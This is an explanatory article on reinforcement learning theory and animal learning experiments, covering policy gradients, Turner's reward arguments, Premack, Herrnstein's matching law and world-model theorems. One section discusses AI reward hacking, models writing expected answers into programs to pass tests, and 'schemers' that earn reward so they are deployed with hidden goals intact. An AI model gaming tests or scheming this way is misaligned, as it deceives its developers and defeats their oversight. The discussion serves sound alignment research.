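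$$\text{preference for } a \text{ over } b = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

The preference for action a over action b is log(P(a) / P(b)), which is zero if the two actions are equally likely and positive if a is more likely. A mouse that follows the smell of cheese with probability 0.8 and goes the other way with probability 0.2 has a preference of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 for following it. Reinforcing an action raises the preference for it over the alternatives, and punishing it lowers that preference.

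Mathematical psychologists have proposed several rules for how payoffs change these odds. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (Wechsler, Shearer and Erk, 2025) uses one in which a behaviour's probability is its share of all payoffs so far. If two behaviours have each earned 1, another payoff of 1 to either raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.67. If each has earned 10, the same payoff raises it only to 0.52. Payoffs in this model cannot be negative, so a behaviour becomes less probable only when another earns a payoff. Richard Herrnstein's experiments measured how animals divide their behaviour between sources of reward.

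Policy-gradient methods, which are common in AI, allow punishment too. The simplest version stores a number θ for each action and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_{x} e^{\theta_x}}$$

The preference for a over b is then just θ_a − θ_b. After taking action a and receiving reward R, the algorithm makes the following changes, as set out in *3. Excercise Sheet* by Döring, Ferdinand and Klein, from a university course:

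$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha (R - b)\,(1 - \pi(a)), \qquad \theta_x \leftarrow \theta_x - \alpha (R - b)\,\pi(x) \ \text{ for every other action } x$$

Here α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step, and b is a number called the baseline.

Suppose α = 1, b = 0, and a mouse that learns in this way is equally likely to follow the smell or go against it. It follows the smell, finds the cheese and receives a reward of 1. The θ for following rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the θ for going against the smell falls by 0.5. The preference for following therefore rises from 0 to 1, and its probability rises from 0.50 to e / (e + 1) = 0.73. The mouse's drive towards the cheese, compared with a random mouse, has risen from 0 to 0.23.

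If the mouse had gone against the smell and received −1, the θ for that action would have fallen by 0.5 and the other θ would have risen by 0.5. The resulting policy is the same, so nobody could tell from the new probabilities whether the mouse had been rewarded or punished.

With a third action, staying put, the two differ:

| | Follow the smell | Go against it | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
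| After a reward of 1 for following | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After a reward of −1 for going against | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The reward raises the preference for following over both alternatives by 1. The punishment makes the mouse avoid one action but leaves it indifferent between the other two.

### The baseline and the advantage function

If b is 1 instead of 0, a reward of 1 gives R − b = 0 and the policy does not change. If b is 2, the same reward acts as a punishment and reduces the probability of following the smell from 0.50 to 0.27. The sign of a reward therefore does not determine whether it strengthens the action before it.

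But the cheese still matters when b = 1. If the mouse had followed the smell and found nothing, its reward would have been 0 and the probability of following would have fallen to 0.27. The cheese kept it at 0.50. The definition compares the mouse with one that found nothing, so the cheese counts as reinforcement even though the probability was the same before and after the mouse found it.

In the algorithm, b is a number rather than an alternative policy, but it usually serves a similar purpose. A common choice for b is the average reward so far, which estimates how well the agent's current policy does. In this example, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for following the smell and 0 for going against it. The next table shows how its preference for following the smell changes after one trial, depending on b and on which way it went.

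| Value of b | Change if it followed | Change if it went against | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

With b = 0 the mouse learns only from finding cheese, and with b = 1 only from missing it. The average update is the same in every row. The course notes *Multi-armed Bandits* explain that the baseline affects how much the updates vary but not their expected value, provided the baseline does not depend on the action chosen. Here, setting the baseline to the average reward of 0.5 removes the variation completely.

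The advantage function builds the comparison into the value of an action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \sum_{x} \pi(x \mid s)\, Q(s,x)$$

Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of these values over the actions it might take, weighted by how likely it is to take them. An action with a positive advantage is better than what the agent would do on average.

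The advantage is a drive towards reward in which the baseline is the agent's own current policy and the behaviour compared with it is taking action a once. For the mouse that follows the smell half the time, V is 0.5, so following the smell has an advantage of 0.5 and going against it has an advantage of −0.5. Once the mouse follows the smell 80% of the time, V is 0.8 and the advantage of following is only 0.2. If the mouse always follows the smell, the advantage is zero and it learns nothing more from the cheese, although its drive towards the cheese, measured against a random mouse, is at its largest.

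On average, each trial changes θ for an action by α × π(a) × A(s,a). If the agent almost never takes an action, θ for that action will therefore hardly change, however large the action's advantage.

### What an agent pursues after reinforcement

An agent does not necessarily pursue the consequence that reinforced its behaviour. Suppose a trainer always puts the cheese at the left end of the corridor. The mouse turns left, gets the cheese, and becomes 73% likely to turn left again, so it now has a drive of 0.23 towards both the cheese and the left end. If the trainer moves the cheese to the right end, a mouse that has learned to seek cheese will turn right. A mouse that has only learned to turn left will have a drive of −0.23 towards the cheese, even though cheese reinforced its left turns.

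Thorndike's theory predicts the second mouse's behaviour. He rejected the doctrine that needing a certain behaviour helps to create it. In his view, relief from a difficulty strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, even if the animal does not expect the relief. Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats learn this way by making a food less attractive after training.

AI systems can make the same kind of substitution. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites an agent that received reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level. The goal of such systems could also be the reward signal itself.

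### Whether reward becomes the goal

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against concluding from this that a trained agent wants reward. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition is behavioural, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

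In Turner's example, a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot later learns that the button produces reward. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of reward. If the robot cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

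Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans do not make that their overriding aim. Turner uses this example to answer the common objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as getting reward.

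Theorems also show that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that they assume far more exploration than any real agent could safely do. The policy-gradient formula shows why exploration matters. Suppose the robot can only collect trash or press the button, it presses with probability one in a million, and pressing has an advantage of 10. With a learning rate of 1, the average change in θ for pressing is about 0.00001 per trial. But if the robot presses once and R − b is 10, the odds jump to about 485 to 1 in favour of pressing again. Turner accepts that such early accidents could create a habit, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

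Turner says that AI designers often treat reward as a measure of how good each outcome is, whereas he thinks of it as a tool for shaping the agent. A dog trainer, for example, might reward steps towards a trick even though those steps are worthless in themselves. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in theories of human agency, where reward is supposed both to provide signals for learning and to be what the agent is trying to achieve.

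Turner later limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns how to act without separately learning to predict the results of its actions. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans ahead using predicted rewards. Critics add that the line between model-free methods and planning is not firm, because a model-free method can train a network that learns to plan for reward.

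Turner also assumes that the agent knows nothing about reward when training starts. This is true of the trash robot, but a language model has already read about reward, so training can strengthen reasoning about it from the beginning. Turner has since accepted this and thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning will produce it by itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, have reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without special prompting.

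A model whose reasoning mentions getting a high score may want the score, want something else the score would help it achieve, or simply mean doing the task well. Cheating is ambiguous too. A model that writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests earns undeserved reward, but it may only have learned to make tests pass.

### Motivations that training would select

The behavioural selection model is a recent framework for predicting the motivations of AI systems. An observer starts with the behaviour that training rewards and identifies motivations that could produce it. In this framework, a motivation is a way of predicting a system's choices and need not correspond to a part of the system. Its influence is how much it changes the probabilities of the system's actions. To predict whether a motivation will gain influence, the observer works out which actions it would lead to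 and whether those actions would cause training to strengthen it.

Suppose a model writes programs that have to pass ten tests, one of which is wrong. If it aims to write correct programs, it passes nine and gets a reward of 0.9. If it aims to pass tests, it gets 1. When the two aims are equally influential, the average reward is 0.95, so aiming to pass tests has an advantage of 0.05. Pursuing Turner's red object earned as much as pursuing reward because the two always went together. Here the wrong test separates the intended goal from the reward, and training gradually favours pursuing the reward.

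Seeking reward is only one of the motivations that could earn a system the maximum reward in training. A second kind of system, often called a schemer, has a goal it could achieve only after training, and earns reward so that its developers will deploy it with that goal intact. A third has no overall goal but several narrower motives, such as passing tests or pleasing a grader when either is present. If all three earn the maximum reward, further training on the same tasks gives no reason to expect one over another.

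We need other considerations to judge which of these motives is more likely. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to represent than a large patchwork, and it copes better with unfamiliar tasks. Rules of thumb are faster because they require no reasoning about training. Many different long-term aims would lead to scheming, so training may be more likely to find one of them. What the model learned from human text before reinforcement learning also matters and may favour the motives the developers intended.

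Developers can distinguish between some of a system's possible motives by credibly offering it a high reward for harmful behaviour. A system that wants reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards, whereas one that wants to keep its influence after training should refuse. But a system with the intended motives could also refuse.

The framework is least reliable when the order of events in training matters. If early penalties for a crude form of cheating make a model stop cheating, it may never produce a subtler form that would have earned more reward. The subtler form could have a large advantage, but training could barely reinforce it because its probability would be close to zero.

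## Animal experiments on reinforcement, goals and habits

David Premack tested claims such as Meehl's Weak Law of Effect, the claim that a reinforcer works for any learnable response. He first measured what animals do when nobody requires anything of them, and found that the same event can reinforce one behaviour, have no effect on another and punish a third.

### Premack's principle

Premack gave animals free access to several activities and recorded how long they spent on each. He treated an activity's share of the time as its probability. His principle is that the chance to do a more probable activity reinforces a less probable one, but not the reverse. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), he presented this as a generalisation from a few cases, not as a theory.

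Premack's later essay *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom* describes a test with four monkeys. All four spent the most time opening a hinged door, less pressing a lever, and the least turning a crank. The monkeys turned the crank more when doing so gave them access to the lever, but they did not open the door more for the same reward. Access to the lever therefore reinforced one response and not another, contrary to the Weak Law.

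Food is the usual reward in animal laboratories, but eating can also be the behaviour that is rewarded. Premack gave children access to a pinball machine and a dish of chocolates. Most spent more time playing than eating. These children ate an average of five chocolates when both were freely available, and 26 when they had to eat in order to play.

In 1962, Premack reversed which of two activities reinforced the other in the same rats. When the rats had plenty of water, they spent more time running in a wheel than drinking, and they drank three or four times as much as usual if drinking unlocked the wheel. When they were thirsty, drinking became the more probable activity, and they ran more if running let them drink.

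The principle also covers punishment. An animal should do less of an activity if doing it forces the animal into a less probable one. Premack and James Terhune tested this with mildly thirsty rats, which were most likely to drink, less likely to run, and least likely to press a lever. A motor then forced the rats to run whenever they pressed the lever or drank. They pressed the lever more and drank less, so forced running reinforced lever pressing and punished drinking.

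### The response-deprivation rule

Premack usually let an animal do one unit of the rewarded activity for each unit of the required one. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, showed that this ratio matters. They gave 39 students five minutes with a wheel and a metal bar, and 36 of them spent more time turning the wheel than pressing the bar. They then locked the wheel and made each press of the bar release it for ten seconds.

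According to Premack's principle, all 36 students should have pressed the bar more than before. Of the 18 who had pressed it least in the free period, 14 pressed it more, but only 7 of the other 18 did. Most of the latter group could already turn the wheel for as long as they wanted by pressing the bar at their usual rate.

In another experiment, students had to turn the wheel ten times for each press of the bar. Twenty-one students preferred the wheel, but their usual amount of turning would have earned fewer presses than they usually made. Sixteen of them turned the wheel more, and the median number of wheel movements rose from 323 to 695, so a less probable activity had reinforced a more probable one. When the experimenters forbade other students to press the bar, those students turned the wheel less, which suggests that the increase was not just a way of filling the time.

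In 1974, William Timberlake and James Allison developed this finding into the response-deprivation rule. A requirement reinforces a behaviour if

$$\frac{I}{C} > \frac{O_i}{O_c}$$

where I is the amount of the required behaviour that earns an amount C of the other activity, and Oᵢ and O꜀ are the amounts of each that the animal does when both are free. When the inequality holds, an animal that kept to its usual amount of the required behaviour would get less than its usual amount of the other activity. If the inequality is reversed, the animal would get more of the other activity than it wants, and the required behaviour should decline.

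Heth and Warren (1978), in *Response deprivation and response satiation as determinants of instrumental performance*, tested both predictions. Sixteen students could press one button to see coloured lights and another to hear a recording of Terry Riley's *In C*. After a four-minute free period, the experimenters disconnected the music button and played music only after every five seconds of lights. Half the students heard one second of music each time, and the other half heard fifteen.

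| Average for eight students | 1 second of music | 15 seconds of music |
|---|---|---|
| Lights in the free period, Oᵢ | 75 s | 81 s |
| Music in the free period, O꜀ | 113 s | 93 s |
| Oᵢ / O꜀ | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| I / C | 5 | 0.33 |
| Music that the usual amount of lights would bring | 15 s | 243 s |
| Lights under the requirement | 159 s | 37 s |

Every student in the first column chose more lights than before, and every student in the second chose fewer. The same piece of music acted as a reward or a punishment depending on how much of it came with the lights. The design exaggerates the decline, because playing fifteen seconds of music after every five seconds of lights limited the lights to 60 seconds, but no student reached that limit. The result also held when Heth and Warren calculated lights as a share of the time without music. That share rose from 60% to 77% in the first group and fell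 from 58% to 31% in the second.

The rule explains why Premack's principle often works. If one unit of the required activity earns one unit of the rewarded activity, I/C is 1, and the inequality holds whenever the animal usually does more of the rewarded activity than of the required one. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, therefore treat Premack's results as a special case of the rule. They also report that schoolchildren who preferred colouring to arithmetic did more colouring when this was the only way to get enough arithmetic problems.

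Which activity reinforces the other can reverse without any change in hunger or thirst. Timberlake and Wozny (1979), in *Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes*, kept rats equally hungry and changed only the schedule linking the two activities. In each condition, a rat that did its usual amount of the required activity would have got a third of its usual amount of the activity used as the reward. The rats ran more to get food when food was scarce, and ate more to unlock the wheel when running was scarce. The increases were smaller in control sessions that restricted the reward activity by similar amounts but required nothing in return.

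The response-deprivation rule answers the charge of circularity because an experimenter can calculate from free behaviour whether a requirement will reinforce a behaviour before imposing it. But the rule uses only total amounts, which are sometimes not enough. Gawley, Timberlake and Lucas (1987), in *System-Specific Differences in Behavior Regulation*, let rats earn their usual amount of water by running their usual amount. Under the rule, this should have changed nothing, but the rats ran more than usual and drank less. The running that did not lead to drinking was close to their usual total, as if running to get water did not count towards the running they wanted to do anyway.

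### The matching law

In 1961, Richard Herrnstein let pigeons choose between two keys that they could peck for food. *Sobre a lei do efeito* (Herrnstein, 2008), the Portuguese translation of a 1970 article, describes the experiment. From time to time, food became available on each key, and the next peck on that key delivered it. The two keys together supplied at most 40 rewards an hour, and Herrnstein varied how many came from each.

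The birds' share of pecks on a key closely matched the share of rewards it supplied. Writing B for the number of pecks on each key and R for the number of rewards, the matching law is

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1 + B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

For example, a key that supplies 30 of the 40 rewards should get 75% of the pecks. The birds made about 100 pecks for each reward, so the procedure did not force this result. With the rewards split equally, a bird could have made anything from 0.5% to 99.5% of its pecks on one key.

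The result depended on a delay in the procedure: neither key gave food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. Without this delay, birds tended to peck the two keys equally often, however the experimenter divided the food.

Other animals often follow the law less exactly. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a more general version:

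$$\log\frac{B_1}{B_2} = a \log\frac{R_1}{R_2} + \log b$$

Here b measures any bias towards one option, and a measures how sensitive the animal is to the difference in rewards. In animal experiments a is about 0.8, so an animal without bias would respond about 2.4 times as often on a key that supplied three times as many rewards as the other. Rats pressing two levers in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* also favoured the richer lever less than exact matching predicts.

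Matching might suggest that animals are trying to get as much food as possible. In Herrnstein's procedure, food that is ready stays there until the bird collects it, so the bird gets more food if it occasionally visits the key that provides food less often. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* points out that animals match consistently mainly in tasks like this, where matching is close to the best strategy.

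But a bird that divided its time equally between the keys would also collect nearly all the food. Measured against that baseline, the matching bird's drive towards food would be close to zero, even though the food controls its choices closely. A small drive can mean that the environment rewards many different policies about equally.

Another of Herrnstein's examples suggests that pigeons do not simply maximise food. Two birds could get food for the first peck after 15 minutes, and typically pecked more than 300 times for each reward. Herrnstein and a colleague then also required a minimum number of pecks for each reward. The birds could have met it by carrying on as before, but a minimum of just 40 made both peck less. With a minimum of 240, one almost stopped pecking and lost most of its food.

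Herrnstein extended his law to a single behaviour by treating everything else the animal does as the alternative. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* gives the formula as

$$B = \frac{kR}{R + R_e}$$

where k is the highest possible rate of the behaviour, R is the rate of reward for it, and Rₑ is the rate of reward for everything else. Suppose a rat can press a lever at most 60 times a minute, earns 100 rewards an hour for pressing, and gets the equivalent of 20 from other activities. The formula predicts 50 presses a minute. If other activities become worth 100 rewards an hour, the rat should press only 30 times a minute, although pressing pays exactly what it did before and nobody has punished it.

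### Whether punishment subtracts from reward

Punishment might work in the same indirect way. An electric shock for pecking a key could cancel some of the value of the food that the key supplies. It could instead strengthen the alternatives, so that a shock for pecking one key works like extra food on the other. Both theories predict that birds will move away from a key if only pecks on that key are shocked, so an experiment has to punish pecks on both keys to distinguish the theories.

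Suppose two keys supply 40 and 20 rewards an hour, and each also gives shocks that are equivalent to 10 rewards an hour.

| Theory | Effective rewards on the two keys | Share of pecks on the richer key |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 40 and 20 | 67% |
| Shocks subtract from reward | 30 and 10 | 75% |
| Shocks strengthen the other key | 50 and 30 | 63% |

In 1980, Peter de Villiers ran this kind of test with pigeons, giving equal rates of shock on two keys that supplied different amounts of food. The birds' preference for the key that supplied more food grew stronger, as the subtraction theory predicts.

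In the policy-gradient algorithm, by contrast, an equal penalty for every action cancels out on average, so it doesn't change preferences. The pigeons behaved as if the ratio of the remaining rewards mattered rather than their difference.

### Making the goal worthless

Counting lever presses shows how strongly a reward controls a rat's behaviour, but not why the rat presses. Psychologists call the behaviour goal-directed if the rat presses because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. They call it a habit if the sight of the lever triggers the press automatically, whether or not the rat still wants the food.

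Being "goal-directed" in this sense requires more than having a drive. If both kinds of rat press equally often and get the same food, they have the same drive towards it. The post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares the psychologists' distinction with the one between planning and model-free methods in AI. A commenter replied that some model-free systems, including AlphaZero playing without search, still seem fairly goal-directed.

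In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic test of the difference. Rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and also received another kind for free. The experimenters then made one kind unpleasant by letting the rats eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

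The rats that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference. Punishment does not explain it either, because illness had not followed lever pressing and the rats never received the unpleasant food for pressing. The rats must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food. Thorndike's theory, in which the animal need not expect anything, does not account for this.

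However, Thorndike's theory may describe well-practised behaviour. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had pressed a lever 100 times for sucrose pellets with rats that had pressed it 500 times. After he made the sucrose unpleasant, the 100-press rats pressed less than rats that still liked sucrose, but the 500-press rats pressed about as much. A long record of obtaining food is therefore not good evidence that an animal is still acting to get it.

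Choices can become inflexible too. In *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, thirsty rats chose between cocaine and water. When the experimenters let them drink freely before and during the sessions, the rats came to prefer cocaine only gradually over repeated sessions. An animal that chose by the current value of water would have switched as soon as it had drunk enough.

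Whether behaviour becomes habitual depends on more than practice. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which two signals each indicated that pressing a particular lever would produce a reward. In the last three training sessions, rewards followed one of the signals only half the times it was presented. This made pressing goal-directed, so irregular rewards may keep an animal attending to what its actions produce.

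Devaluation tests can also give misleading results, because experimenters often reduce a food's value by letting an animal eat its fill beforehand, which may make the animal less active in general. One solution is to train two actions for two foods. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, for example, rats learned to press a lever for one food and perform a tilting action for another. If a rat then eats its fill of one food and does less of only the action that earned it, a general drop in activity cannot be the reason.

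Repeated testing causes a different problem, because animals press less each time they find that the lever gives no food. In tests on mice, *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* found that the decline in pressing depended on the order of the sessions, not on what the mice had eaten beforehand. An observer who looked only at the decline could have mistaken it for evidence that the mice were pursuing a goal. Conversely, a rat might keep pressing because the aversion it learned in one place does not carry over to another, in which case continued pressing would be little evidence of habit.

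Adams's overtraining result has been difficult to repeat in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day pressed less. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training, using variants of four published tasks. People do have habits outside the laboratory, so the tasks may have been too short or too artificial. People may also think about the instructions in a way that rats cannot. Whatever the reason, knowing how often someone has repeated an action is not enough to show that it is a habit.

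### Making the action useless

Another test leaves the food as attractive as before but removes the animal's influence over it. Psychologists measure this influence by the contingency between action and outcome:

$$\text{contingency} = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

The contingency is calculated in the same way as a drive. If the outcome is worth 1, the contingency is the expected result of acting minus the expected result of not acting.

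Lynn Hammond used this definition in 1980 with thirsty rats that pressed a lever for water. Hammond divided the session into one-second periods. At first, a rat received water with a probability of 0.05 if it pressed during a period, and never if it did not, so the contingency was 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. Hammond then also gave water with a probability of 0.05 in periods without a press. A press was still as likely to produce water as before, but the contingency was now 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and the rats pressed much less.

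Counting how often water follows a press would not have predicted this decline. The basic drive would not have shown it either, because once the contingency is zero, every policy obtains the same amount of water, so every rat's drive towards water is zero. The useful evidence is how the rat's behaviour changes when pressing no longer affects how much water it gets, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of the mouse on ice.

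Herrnstein's formula can also explain Hammond's result without assuming that rats represent the contingency. Free water rewards whatever else the rat is doing, which increases Rₑ, so the formula predicts the same decline. In 1998, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson tested these two explanations by training rats to perform two actions, each for a different food, then giving one of the foods for free. The rats cut back more on the action that earned the free food. If free food merely rewarded other behaviour, it should have affected both actions equally.

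Some procedures make the contingency negative instead of just removing it. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, mice received food at random times, on average about every 80 seconds, but each lever press stopped all food for 20 seconds. A mouse that did not press had about a 22% chance of getting food in any 20 seconds, while a mouse that had just pressed had none, so the contingency was about −0.22. A mouse could stop pressing because pressing prevented it from getting food, so the result does not show how it would respond to an action that had no effect on food.

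The animal's starting rate of pressing also matters. *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* describes mice whose lever presses had produced a cue associated with sucrose. When the cue no longer depended on pressing, mice that had pressed at high or medium rates slowed down, but those with low rates did not. The low-rate mice may have been insensitive to the change, or their pressing may only have had less room to fall.

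Neither kind of test identifies exactly what the animal wants. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it has come to dislike might have wanted the taste, the nourishment or relief from hunger. The same ambiguity arises with the mouse and its cheese.

### Learning that behaviour does not show

The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn the layout of a maze whether or not anyone rewards them, and use this knowledge when they have a reason to. He called this latent learning. In 1930, he and Charles Honzik put hungry rats once a day in a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on.

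For the first ten days, the third group made many more wrong turns than the rats that got food. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, the third group made about as few as the fed rats. If food worked only by gradually strengthening the turns that came before it, one meal should not have removed so many errors at once. The rats must have learned something about the maze while wandering through it without food. The rats that never found food also improved a little, so leaving the maze may have been a mild reward, but that does not explain the third group's sudden improvement.

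On the tenth day, the third group would have shown little drive towards the end of the maze, much like rats that had learned nothing. The food revealed a difference that ten days of records had not shown. What an animal has learned may not show in its behaviour at all if the experimenter never adds a consequence that the animal cares about.

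## Mathematical results on goals and predictive models of the environment

Tolman and Honzik's rats had learned something about their maze before food gave them a reason to use it. This knowledge is an example of a predictive model. An observer also needs a predictive model to calculate the rats' drive, but the two models are separate, so the rats' model can be wrong even when the observer's is right.

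### The observer's model and the agent's model

Suppose the cheese is at the left end of the corridor and the mouse walks to the right. According to the observer's model, the mouse has a negative drive towards cheese. The mouse might dislike cheese, or it might like cheese but wrongly believe the cheese is on the right.

Let b be the probability that the mouse gives to the cheese being on the left, and let v be how much more it values getting the cheese than missing it. By the mouse's own lights, the expected value of going left minus that of going right is

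$$b\,v - (1-b)\,v = (2b-1)\,v$$

A mouse that dislikes cheese (v = −1) and is fairly sure the cheese is on the left (b = 0.9) gets −0.8. A mouse that likes cheese (v = 1) but is fairly sure the cheese is on the right (b = 0.1) also gets −0.8. If the mice choose by comparing expected values, they behave identically, because belief and desire affect the choice only through their product.

The experimenter can tell the two mice apart by putting cheese right in front of them. A mouse that eats it probably likes cheese and was mistaken earlier about where the cheese was. The test works because the experimenter can safely assume that the mouse knows about cheese right in front of it. An observer who knows either what an agent believes or what it wants can learn something about the other.

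### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, start from known goals and work out the model. They prove that an agent that does well enough on sufficiently varied multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. A later version of the paper, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, sets out the assumptions:

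- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions. The probability of each result depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time.
- The agent always knows which state it is in, and does not choose at random.
- The agent can take instructions. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state eventually or on the next move, or a choice between several such sequences.

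A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate that the observer extracts from the policy. The theorem guarantees that

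$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.7.

| Failure rate | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails to achieve them. However, the model can still be inaccurate about rare events. If an event has probability 0.001 and the agent achieves goals perfectly up to depth 100, the model's error can be 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability.

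### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Imagine a mouse that can follow such instructions, and a lever that delivers cheese with probability 0.7. The observer does not know this probability and never sees the lever in use. The observer offers the mouse a choice of two goals:

- Press the red button, then press the lever ten times and get cheese at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then press the lever ten times and get cheese more than k times.

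The mouse has to commit itself with its first action, so the observer only needs to see which button it presses. The number of deliveries in ten presses follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

| k | Chance of at most k deliveries | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

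A perfect mouse switches from blue to red when k reaches 7. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of presses, so the estimate is (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. With a hundred presses, the mouse would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

An imperfect mouse can switch too early or too late, but only within limits. A mouse with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely option if that option is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.55 and 0.75.

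Suppose the mouse wrongly believes that the lever works 30% of the time. It will switch at 3, and the same algorithm will give 0.25, which is close to what the mouse believes but not to how often the lever actually works. Richens and colleagues show that the theorem also holds in this form: if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the algorithm recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

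Because the observer sets the goals, the method avoids the problem of the mouse that walks away from cheese. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and this theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal. Someone who has only the policy lacks both the goal and the model.

### Short-sighted agents and lookup tables

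The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose a mouse has two levers, wants cheese from its next press, and always picks the left one. This shows only that the left lever is at least as likely to deliver cheese as the right one. The levers could work 90% and 10% of the time, or 2% and 1%, or equally often. Richens and colleagues use the case of equal levers to prove that the policy of a perfect short-sighted agent puts no limit on any single probability. An agent can therefore have a large drive without having learned a predictive model that anyone could extract from its behaviour.

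Even for far-sighted agents, "having learned a model" means only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might not use a model to plan. A lookup table like the one in Shah's tic-tac-toe example would satisfy the theorem if it listed a good first move for each of the mouse's instructions. Finding out whether a neural network represents its surroundings internally requires examining its activity, for example with probes.

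The theorem is still stronger than an older result that people often cite for the same conclusion. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", under which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator does not act at random. A regulator that took the same action in every state would meet this condition.

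### Extracting models from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, then compared the probabilities the algorithm extracted with the true ones.

| Steps of experience | Average error at depth 10 | At depth 50 | At depth 600 |
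|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduced the error only up to a point. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models, since even the best-trained agents had tried each action in each state only about a hundred times on average.

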